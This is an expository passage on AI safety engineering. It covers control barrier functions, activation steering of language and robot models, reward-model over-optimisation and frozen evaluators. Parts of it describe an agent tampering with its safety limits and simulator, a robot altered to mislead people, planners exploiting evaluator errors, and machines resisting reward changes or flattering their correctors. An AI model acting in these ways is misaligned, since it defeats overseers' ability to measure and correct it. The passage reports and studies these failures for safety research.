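Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. The proof assumes a known model of the machine, an accurate reading of its state, and a function h whose slope isn't zero at the edge of the safe set. If the inequality can also be satisfied outside the safe set, the controller brings the system back after noise pushes it out. The vehicle doesn't have this protection, because at 10 m/s and 9 m from the wall its brakes are already at their limit and can't recover the missing metre.

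Other work relaxes these assumptions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, so designers can leave a margin for the difference. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) aims to keep the guarantee when the model is uncertain, as on an unfamiliar road surface.

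### The same rule for deception

The braking rule needs a quantity to measure, a limit, a model of how actions change the quantity, and a safe action to fall back on. Suppose designers try to supply all four for "do not deceive". A family member asks the kitchen robot whether the pan is still hot. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to "the pan is hot", and q the probability the person will assign to it after hearing the answer. The rule could require p and q to differ by at most 0.1, which gives h = 0.1 − |p − q|.

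No sensor measures p or q, since p is unlabelled somewhere in the learner and q is in another person's head. A probe like the one described earlier might estimate p, but estimating q requires a model of the listener. If the estimate of q can be wrong by 0.3, the robot has to subtract 0.3 from the limit, just as the vehicle added 2 m to its threshold. The estimated difference would then have to be −0.2 or less, which is impossible, so the override would block every answer.

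Better measurements wouldn't make this a rule against deception. A person who distrusts the robot may refuse to believe an honest answer, which would violate the rule. The robot could also mislead someone about a matter the rule doesn't cover. For example, "I turned the stove off an hour ago" may be true but leave the person with a false belief about the pan. The designers would have to specify which beliefs matter, and how to treat jokes, surprise parties and simplified explanations for children.

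A rule against deception also lacks a safe fallback. A stopped vehicle can't hit the wall, but a robot that stays silent when someone asks about a hot pan may cause a burn, and its silence may itself mislead. Designers could enforce a narrower rule, such as one that forbids the robot to report a temperature more than 2 degrees from its thermometer's reading. That rule would still allow most kinds of deception, and a capable planner can look for ways around any rule.

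### Ethics modules

Some roboticists have tried to put ethical rules in a separate module anyway. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech proposed an *ethical governor* for armed military robots, by analogy with the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that selects actions. It applies prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and permits lethal force only if an obligation calls for it and no prohibition applies. It also weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military aim.

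Some of these rules are similar to the braking example. To enforce a ban on firing within a set distance of a hospital, the robot needs little more than an accurate map and its own position, but to enforce a ban on attacking civilians, it has to recognise who is a civilian. If the governor mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it can approve an unlawful attack even though it has applied every rule correctly.

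In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a working ethical layer and tested how easily they could misuse it. They used two 60 cm humanoid Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two marked spots served as buttons, one correct and the other carrying a penalty. The red robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was correct, while the blue robot had the ethical layer and knew the answer.

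About once a second, the layer evaluated five options for the blue robot: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the "person" would follow any pointing, and scored each outcome by how far the person ended up from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and standing a metre or more away scored almost 1. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, the layer replaced the robot's current behaviour with the best option.

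The ethical robot behaved as intended. When the person headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one, and otherwise it didn't interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determined whose outcome counted. When the robot scored its own outcome instead of the person's, it walked to the correct button and ignored the person. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the robot pointed people who were heading for the correct button to the wrong one, and didn't intervene when people were already heading for the wrong one.

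The design made this result almost certain, because the robot uses the same predictions whichever score it maximises. The demonstration was also small, and its stand-in for a person always followed advice. Still, it is a useful reminder that if a fixed module is small enough for people to inspect, someone can also change it, by malice or by mistake. The changed version is more harmful because an ethical robot has information about what people want. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They expected determined designers and hackers to get round this, and concluded that preventing misuse would take laws as well as engineering.

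### Correcting a generative model while it runs

The deception rule failed partly because an ordinary override can't use the learner's concepts. *Activation steering* may avoid this limitation. It changes a network's internal activity as it produces an answer or a movement, without retraining it. The override then acts between the learner's concepts and its behaviour.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes such a system in control engineering terms. A sensor, usually a probe, turns the network's activity into a reading of something like toxicity. An actuator turns the desired change in that reading into a change in the activity. The controller does nothing when the reading is already within limits, a range called the dead zone. Many simpler methods make the same change to the activity every time, whether or not it is needed.

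Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, give a formula for the smallest correction. If x is the network's activity at one layer and W holds the weights of a linear probe, the reading is W·x. When the reading is above a limit c, the controller adds

(c − W·x) W / |W|²

In a made-up example with two units, W = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), so the reading is 10. With a limit of 5, the correction is (−5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activity is (1.4, 0.2), and its reading is exactly 5. The formula always brings the reading to the limit, but the probe may not measure the right thing, and the final text may not reflect the reading.

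Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on three language models. Tighter limits steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even extreme settings didn't eliminate it. Results on unfamiliar material varied by model. When they steered the models from English to Spanish, a separate classifier gave Gemma's output an average 0.913 probability of being Spanish on familiar material but only 0.287 on prompts containing computer code. Llama and Mistral stayed at about 0.9 on the same prompts. Steering also worked less well once the unwanted quality had appeared in the text, so it should act early. The same method can also increase a harmful trait, as with the minus sign in the ethical robot.

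In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5, a network that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. When asked to pick up a mug of coffee, the unmodified robot took it by the handle in 14% of 50 attempts and put a finger in the coffee in the rest. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised the share of handle grasps to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, it chose the banana in 52% of attempts without steering and in all 50 with it. Steering also raised its choice of a glass bowl over a plastic one for the oven from 48% to 100%.

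The correction added only about 1% to computing time. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the robot handled the right object, even if it didn't finish the job. They fitted the probes to earlier runs of the unmodified robot, so a probe may separate bananas from forks in that scene without representing danger in general.

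A plain override that clipped the robot's motor commands was enough to enforce a purely geometric limit. In simulation, the robot had to lift objects no more than 10 cm, or at least 20 cm, while carrying them. The 20 cm minimum needed a 4 cm margin, because the arm can rise only so far in one step and had to start early. Generating up to 100 candidate movements and picking one that obeyed the limit took almost seven times as long as normal and succeeded less than 10% of the time. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't claim that steering guarantees safety, and suggest combining it with filters that do limit the robot's actions.

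Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply control barrier functions to language models. They train neural networks to separate the internal activity behind safe and unsafe answers, and use each network's output as h. At every token, the controller checks whether the activity is on the unsafe side and, if so, makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. The method can combine several barriers into one:

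B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh[1]) + … + e^(−κh[K]))

B is a smooth approximation of the smallest margin, and κ sets how closely B follows it. With margins of 0.5 and 0.1 and κ = 10, B is about 0.098. Because B is never higher than the smallest margin, keeping B above zero keeps every margin above zero.

On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. The model originally gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.86%. Correcting each token added 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

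The size of the correction depends on a strength setting. In a second test on the same model, the researchers varied the strength and measured how often attacks adapted to the defence succeeded, how often the model refused harmless requests, and how well it did on a general-knowledge test:

| Strength | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7 |
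| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8 |

Even at a strength of 0.01, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0, while the other three models that Tran and colleagues tested lost less than two points. At high strength the model is much harder to misuse, but largely because it is less useful in general.

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected activity satisfies the barrier condition, under assumptions about how the activity changes from one token to the next. They acknowledge that this protects people only if the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of "safe", and that it gives no strict guarantee about the text. The mathematics is much the same as in the braking example, but the evidence for h is weaker because h comes from a classifier's training data rather than the physics of stopping.

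A controller may also be unable to produce some behaviours. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment that used corrections in conversation to try to set how formal a small Gemma model's writing was. After five turns, the levels of formality that the corrections could reliably produce covered barely half the range. The experiment used prompts, so it doesn't measure the limits of activation steering, but designers of any override need to know whether the machine can produce the safe behaviour.

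Amo Alonso and Pavone also point out that researchers have designed and tested these controllers one at a time, while a deployed system would run several together. A correction inside the kitchen robot's network would change the commands that reach the filter on its motors, and an owner's new instruction could change what both must handle. Control engineers have methods for coordinating fast and slow controllers, but nobody has applied them to a full set of controllers for a generative model.

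## Why a fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the learner grows

An override works best on things designers can measure, such as distance or force. A machine meant to care about people also needs an evaluator that scores plans by how they affect people. Even if designers test this evaluator for months before freezing it, it becomes less reliable over time because the learner keeps getting better at finding plans and keeps revising its concepts.

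### A frozen score for happy people

LeCun suggested that his machine should find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, but he didn't explain how the cost module would detect either. In his reply, Byrnes filled in the missing steps with a guess he calls the *Prosociality Score Model*.

Engineers record video while the robot moves around at random. Paid workers then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it, whether people nearby feel joy, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into one score, which pain lowers, and train a neural network to predict the score from any frame. They then freeze the network and add it to the cost module, next to the terms for hunger and curiosity.

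If all five ratings count equally, with pain subtracted, the highest possible score is 4 × 10 − 1 = 39. A pleasant family dinner might get 6 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 3 for praise and 1 for pain, a total of 25. A robot that straps people down and keeps them on heroin drips could score 39, because they would thank it repeatedly in their delirium. This is the danger Byrnes sees in sympathy alone. The fault is in the questions, so it would remain even if the network predicted the workers' ratings perfectly. A high score doesn't prove that the robot would want this, but Byrnes thinks a failure of this general kind is likely.

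The network won't predict the ratings perfectly either, because it has to generalise from the frames that workers rated to everything the robot will ever see. In Byrnes's example, a robot discovers that films of happy people score well and starts making its own. While changing the settings in a video editor, it finds a texture that gets an absurdly high score. The texture means nothing to a person, and nothing like it appeared in the network's training data. Such inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and researchers have found them for every kind of neural network they have examined closely.

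The critic has a similar problem with plans that nobody has tried. A robot that can invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything in its memory, and the critic will rate some of them far too highly.

Planning makes both problems worse because it effectively searches for the evaluator's errors. A plan chosen at random will rarely land on the evaluator's biggest mistake, but a planner looks for the highest score, whether or not that score is deserved. Designers would call the resulting plan an exploit, but to the machine it looks like an unusually clever solution. Byrnes therefore describes the machine as an adversary of its own evaluator, although it needs no hostile intention. If the network were retrained to ignore one texture, the planner could still find another, and nobody knows how to make a network robust against this kind of search.

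### The winning plan's score is partly luck

A short calculation puts numbers on the effect that led the robot, when it compared fifty shortcuts, to pick the one whose risk it had most underestimated. Let each plan's score be its true value plus an error, where both are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it, and the best of a million is 4.86 above it. That gives these averages for the winning plan:

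| Plans compared | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Half of the winning score is error in every row, because value and error vary equally. In general, the share of the score that comes from value is Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula for normally distributed values and errors. If the errors had variance 3, only a quarter of the score would come from value, and the best of 1,000 plans would score 6.5 but be worth 1.6.

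The evaluator is the same in every row of the table. Engineers who tested it on random plans would correctly find an average error of zero. The error in the plan the robot carries out grows only because the robot compares more plans.

The true value of the chosen plan also grows, however. In this model, a robot that compares a million plans does better than one that compares ten. The calculation predicts that the chosen plan will turn out worse than estimated, but on its own it gives no reason to expect disaster.

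One possible reason is how the errors are distributed. Normal errors have *light tails*, meaning very large ones are extremely rare. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x², about one plan in 1,000 has an error above 32, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. If true values are still normal, even the best of a million plans is worth only about 5. A large search then almost always selects the plan with the largest error, which on average is worth hardly more than a random plan. The texture in the robot's film would be an error of this sort.

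Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for when someone optimises it hard. If errors have sufficiently heavy tails and don't depend on true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields plans no better than average. The same selection yields plans of ever higher true value when errors have very light tails and true value has no upper limit.

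Their result also undermines a standard safeguard. Developers often penalise a system for departing from its original behaviour, and measure the change by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two systems choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. When the errors have heavy tails, a system can get a huge average score while hardly changing its behaviour. Under the 1/x² rule, errors above a million normally occur once in a trillion actions. Raising that to once in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The system behaves as before 99.999% of the time, and the remaining cases add little to the penalty.

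It isn't clear how often real evaluators have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict what people prefer, by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. The researchers warn that future evaluators may differ. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they say is probably false in practice.

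### Experiments on over-optimisation

Researchers can measure the effect in language models, because developers train them partly against reward models. Establishing the true quality of thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

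At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score fell while the small one's kept rising. When the language model wrote n answers and the small evaluator picked the best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the evaluator. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

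Independent normal errors can't cause a fall like this, so the evaluators must have had another kind of fault. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the move to outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the evaluator may learn to always score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far too long to be useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer long answers, that reward models can pick up this bias, and that many evaluations now control for length.

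In one experiment, increasing the learner's size alone did not make it exploit the evaluator more. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores hardly changed. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator on purpose. They warned that their formulas may fail for systems that can.

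More recent experiments ask how much optimisation an evaluator can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they let the evaluators choose among as many as 8,192 answers. They also proved that, in a simplified model, the gain over the original system can't exceed

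σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks making things worse.

The ceiling rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. Ignoring small constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%, and doubling it would take about a trillion. The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, even when added noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest evaluator, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. The judge was a network, not a person, and the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training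 a new language model.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which evaluators that reason before giving a verdict consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks. Their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers optimised a language model against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that several earlier evaluations had already distinguished an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the system trained on it. A fixed module's high test score before installation is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will remain when a planner is optimised against it.

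### From disappointment to catastrophe

In these experiments, over-optimisation produced bad answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when it would produce something much worse. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reaches them. In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. An untrained robot falls over and lies harmlessly on the floor, but a very capable robot with a slightly wrong objective can rearrange the world to suit that objective.

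A safe objective must provably contain at least D/p bits of information about what its designers want. D measures the gap between the level of value the designers would accept and the much lower level they could expect from a capable agent with an arbitrary objective. p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If the two levels of value are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits. It needs so many because the designers have to cover a huge number of alternatives in case their preferred outcomes turn out to be impossible.

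That is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The requirement becomes impractical only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare, as Marklund and colleagues believe they are. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designers would need millions or billions of them.

The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so an objective that correctly scores a scalded child in the kitchen does not help score a scalded child in the bathroom. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to persist in an extension where similar outcomes share a value, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. A learner that already has a good concept of injury might need far less information than the theorem requires. The result is best read as a warning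 about very capable agents whose evaluators generalise badly, and the Prosociality Score Model might well be such an evaluator.

### When the learner's concepts change

So far the evaluator's inputs have kept their meaning. In a machine that goes on learning, they may not.

Suppose the harm module reads one unit in the robot's network that is active when somebody is hurt, and adds 10 to the cost whenever that unit is active. After a year of further training, the network represents injury with several other units, and the old unit responds to bandages. The module's code hasn't changed, but it now penalizes bandages instead of injuries, so the robot tends to avoid first aid.

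A module can avoid this by taking raw video as input, as the Prosociality Score Model does. That works for judging the present, but LeCun's planner predicts representations rather than images, so an evaluator that takes video can't score its plans directly. Engineers could freeze the part of the network that forms the representations, though that part could then never improve. They could also keep retraining the connection between the module and the learner, as with Byrnes's Thought Assessors, but then a learned part again determines what the fixed part responds to.

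An *ontological shift* is harder to repair. The learner's basic concepts change, and what the designers wanted it to value no longer has a clear counterpart among them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a concept such as human flourishing as a fuzzy bundle of associations. These go together in ordinary life, but new knowledge or technology can separate them, so that a plan fits some very well and others badly. He gives the mild example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might or might not count as helping them.

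A person who is unsure about a case can think about it from several angles and notice how each one feels. A machine that only has a high value attached to its concept of flourishing has no such feelings to consult. Byrnes thinks it might settle on a preference more or less at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. It might also form better concepts that carry no value, and end up indifferent to people. He suspects that designers underestimate the problem because, when they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them. They bring their whole moral sense to the concept, so it appears to extend reliably to strange cases.

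One obvious objection is that language models already give sensible answers about strange cases. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't new to the models. A commenter on the post was not convinced, and argued that models such as Claude do apply moral intuitions, whatever their source, to somewhat unfamiliar situations, and that much of human morality also comes from culture and argument rather than innate drives. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and were not troubled by their suffering, though they presumably had the same drives as people today. This is a good argument against relying on drives alone. It also weakens the case for a fixed module, because it implies that the better values came from the part that kept learning.

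How often a serious shift would happen is also uncertain. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued that even losing faith in God is a fairly small change, because a world of people and objects remains. Coming to see the world as microscopic particles instead would be a much bigger change. Byrnes believes that a machine could go through severe shifts just by thinking hard about philosophy, so keeping new technology away from it would not be enough to prevent them.

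Some researchers hope to find concepts so precise that no future discovery could make them ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't think this is hopeless, but such a concept would also have to be safe for a powerful machine to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help protect the world from other machines. He knows of none that meets all these conditions.

### Two dilemmas

Byrnes uses *sculpting* to mean the way rewards shape an agent's desires, which he separates from learning facts. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a belief, but their desires stay the same. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. A capable machine must keep learning facts, but designers could slow or stop changes to its desires.

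He calls the problem raised earlier *over-sculpting*, in which desires fit the reward so closely that they fit its errors too. *Under-sculpting* means that the desires stop changing too soon, so the machine still has them in situations where they no longer fit. Under-sculpting also makes the machine harder to predict, because its remaining desires depend on what it happened to learn first. A machine can have both faults. For example, it might exploit the reward for praise while relying on an outdated concept of a person.

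Stopping all training early is a standard way to keep a network from fitting its data too closely. It works when the pattern engineers want is simple and the network learns it before the quirks of the data. Byrnes considers this method too crude and doubts that desires work this way. If a desire to seem honest is easier to learn than a desire to be honest, stopping early could preserve the wrong one.

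He prefers to stop updates selectively, and thinks human compassion may depend on this. In one of his thought experiments, an all-powerful being offers you a bubble tea for your spouse if you press a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Most people would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, people learn what suffering in others looks like when those others are physically present, and the learning pauses when they aren't, so years of distance don't teach people to stop caring about those who are absent.

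By 2026 Byrnes thought he had overestimated the pause's role. He now says that a pause by itself produces things like phobias and excessive caution. The refusal to press the button depends on a reward that responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

His 2026 notes describe the remaining difficulty as two dilemmas. One, the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*, concerns a system that trains the machine's gut reactions by labeling things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the machine keeps updating from the labels, Goodhart's law applies, because the labels will eventually stop matching what the designers meant, for example after a new invention. If the machine stops updating, ontological shift applies, because its old reactions attach to concepts whose meanings have changed.

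The *value drift dilemma* is about whether designers should lock in a value such as the wrongness of torture. Locking it in rules out moral progress and makes the machine brittle, but if designers don't lock it in, they can't work out what the machine will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

Byrnes says he used to reject each idea because of one side of a dilemma, then reject its replacement because of the other. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable, and thinks they would apply to the future of human society even if nobody could ever build AGI. His tentative answer is mostly to keep updating values, as people already do, rather than lock them in. His plan for a machine that only advises people would postpone some of the shifts. He would also rely on the machine's own foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

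This is a reasonable choice between bad options, but it carries the danger of over-optimisation shown in the experiments. It also depends on the machine having good values by the time it starts to protect them. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because human values drift across billions of individuals who can resist each other's mistakes, while one dominant machine would have no such check.

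### Tampering with the evaluator or its inputs

A capable machine could also raise its score by interfering with the evaluation, which is called *reward tampering*. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a software agent that runs an electricity grid and loses points for outages. Most outages happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit and equipment shuts itself down, so the agent loosens the limits. The new settings would fail the company's simulated safety tests, so it alters the simulator too. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a disastrous blackout.

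Locked hardware could keep the robot from rewriting its harm module, but the robot could still cover a camera or feed the module footage that shows no harm.

Whether a machine has an incentive to tamper with its evaluator depends on how it scores plans. Suppose the kitchen robot considers disabling its harm module and then taking the short route past the toddler. If its present module scores the predicted scene, it detects a burned child and gives the plan a bad score. If the robot instead predicts the module's output after the tampering, that output is zero, and the plan gets an excellent score. LeCun's design contains both kinds of evaluation, the first in the fixed cost and the second in the critic. A critic with enough experience of faulty or covered sensors might learn to score them favourably.

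Byrnes defends the more hopeful possibility in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't be satisfied by altering their mind to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that plan by their current values and see that it wouldn't save the moon. Byrnes also includes the objection that humans fail at this all the time. People do avoid bad news and talk themselves into comfortable beliefs, so the argument describes a tendency that designers could encourage rather than a guarantee.

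Byrnes uses the same reasoning to warn that a machine may resist changes to its reward. He compares it to a man in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. The man would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because his campaign would then fail. To protect its desires, a machine could avoid experiences that would change them, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, or edit its own learning rate. Whether this resistance is helpful or dangerous depends on whether the machine's desires are good. Byrnes calls the motive to resist a strong default but not inevitable, since people often welcome the ways they change with age.

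### What designers can do about it

The simplest defence is to distrust high scores that the evaluator has little basis for. Designers can train several evaluators and subtract a penalty wherever they disagree, or just average them. Averaging has a clear effect in the selection model. The table shows the best of 1,000 plans, first with one evaluator and then with the average of four:

| Evaluators | Score | True value | Error |
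|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Four, unrelated errors | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Four, half the error variance in common | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the evaluators share some of their mistakes, and adding more evaluators would never remove the shared ones. Evaluators trained on the same ratings by the same workers would presumably all give high marks to the heroin drips, so a penalty for disagreement would not help either. In a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded from experiments that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

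A penalty for uncertainty also penalizes good plans that are new. This may be acceptable for a household robot, because an owner rarely needs an original way to carry a pan. Byrnes rejects this approach for the machines he has in mind, because he expects them to need unusual strategies to compete with dangerous rivals or stop them.

Capping the score would remove heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues note. The texture in the film could then score no higher than a very good family evening. But if both reached the cap, the evaluator would give the robot no reason to prefer the real evening.

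Designers can instead limit how hard the learner optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which says that, under a mild condition, however little information designers can provide, some objective optimised to some limited degree will do better than an agent that knows nothing. The result of Aouad and colleagues suggests setting the limit by letting the allowed KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and gave no better true score at the same KL divergence. Such limits are probably the most dependable remedy for a system with a modest job. But they work by giving up performance, and a company whose competitors optimise harder would be under pressure to relax them.

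The remaining option is to keep updating the evaluator as the learner grows. People watch what the machine does and correct it, the machine asks about cases it is unsure of, and the designers retrain the evaluator. Marklund and colleagues consider this promising because the designers no longer have to foresee everything at the start. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If designers divide the same total amount of optimisation into k rounds and retrain the evaluator before each, the final true score rises by βd × ln(k). Going from one round to ten therefore raises the score as much as going from ten to a hundred. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

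Retraining the evaluator also gives the machine a reason to flatter or mislead the people who supply the corrections. And designers can no longer inspect the evaluator once and then rely on it. They could still fix the procedure for changing it, including who may approve a new version and which tests it must pass. This resembles a constitution with an amendment process more than LeCun's immutable module, and it protects people only while the machine can't control the process.

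## Systems that have been built and tested

Nobody appears to have built the full architecture that LeCun or Byrnes describes. Most existing systems are small simulations that each test one part of the idea, such as a fixed override, a set of needs or concern for others. Several other designs have been proposed but not built.

### An instinct that stays frozen while the agent learns

Two studies from the IT University of Copenhagen come closest to the basic shape of the architecture, a fixed module beside a network that keeps learning. The agent in Grbic and Risi (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, moves around a flat map with four no-go zones. It can't see its goal, so it has to try out noisy movements and learn from the reward. One network learns the route. A second, the instinct network, proposes a movement of its own and sets a number m between 0 and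 1. The agent then carries out

final action = m × learner's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

If the learner's output is a move of 0.1 towards a no-go zone and the instinct's is a move of 0.1 away, setting m = 0.1 gives the learner a weight of 0.1 and the instinct a weight of 0.9. The agent moves 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so it backs off. Simulated evolution set the weights of the instinct network, which stayed fixed for the agent's whole lifetime. The agents learned to reach new targets without entering any of the zones.

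Evolving an instinct takes a lot of computation, because every generation contains whole lifetimes of learning. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, instead trained the instinct on one task where mistakes did no harm. They taught a helper network to reach a goal on an empty map, froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct to keep the helper out of them. They then froze the instinct and paired it with an untrained learner on other tasks. This agent entered hazards significantly less often during training than a standard one, and did the tasks about as well. Letting an ordinary network practise among hazards beforehand also helped, but much less.

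The reward that trained the instinct was

(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside, and r is the progress made towards the goal. Because m is a factor, an instinct that always takes over earns nothing. With m = 1 and progress of 0.02, the reward is 0.3 outside a hazard and −29.7 inside one. But if the agent moves 0.02 away from the goal inside a hazard, the two minus signs cancel, and the formula as printed pays 29.7. This may hardly have mattered, since the helper nearly always headed for the goal. In a less convenient setting, designers could freeze a module that had learned from such a slip.

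The simulator also solved the symbol grounding problem for the instinct by supplying 16 distance readings for hazards, separate from those for goals and buttons. Grbic and Risi assumed that hazards look the same in every task, so the new tasks were a fair test of whether the instinct transfers, but not of whether it would recognise a new kind of danger.

### Built-in needs and a button that satisfies them

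A *homeostatic* agent is rewarded for bringing internal quantities, such as energy, closer to a target. Its drive, D, measures their distance from the target, and the reward at each step is the decrease in D. Some researchers consider this safer than an open-ended reward because the reward is limited by how far the agent was from its target. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether that limit protects the reward from tampering.

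The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It gets a reward for finishing, and it also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent relieves it. D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Over an episode, the rewards add up to

(D[0] − D[1]) + (D[1] − D[2]) + … + (D[T−1] − D[T]) = D[0] − D[T]

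D can't be negative, so the needs can never pay more than 0.75 in total.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75. If the needs then grow to 0.1 each, the growth subtracts 0.03 and a second use adds it back, for no net gain. The best plan is to use the action once or twice and finish the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, and plans of this kind always earned at least 1.46.

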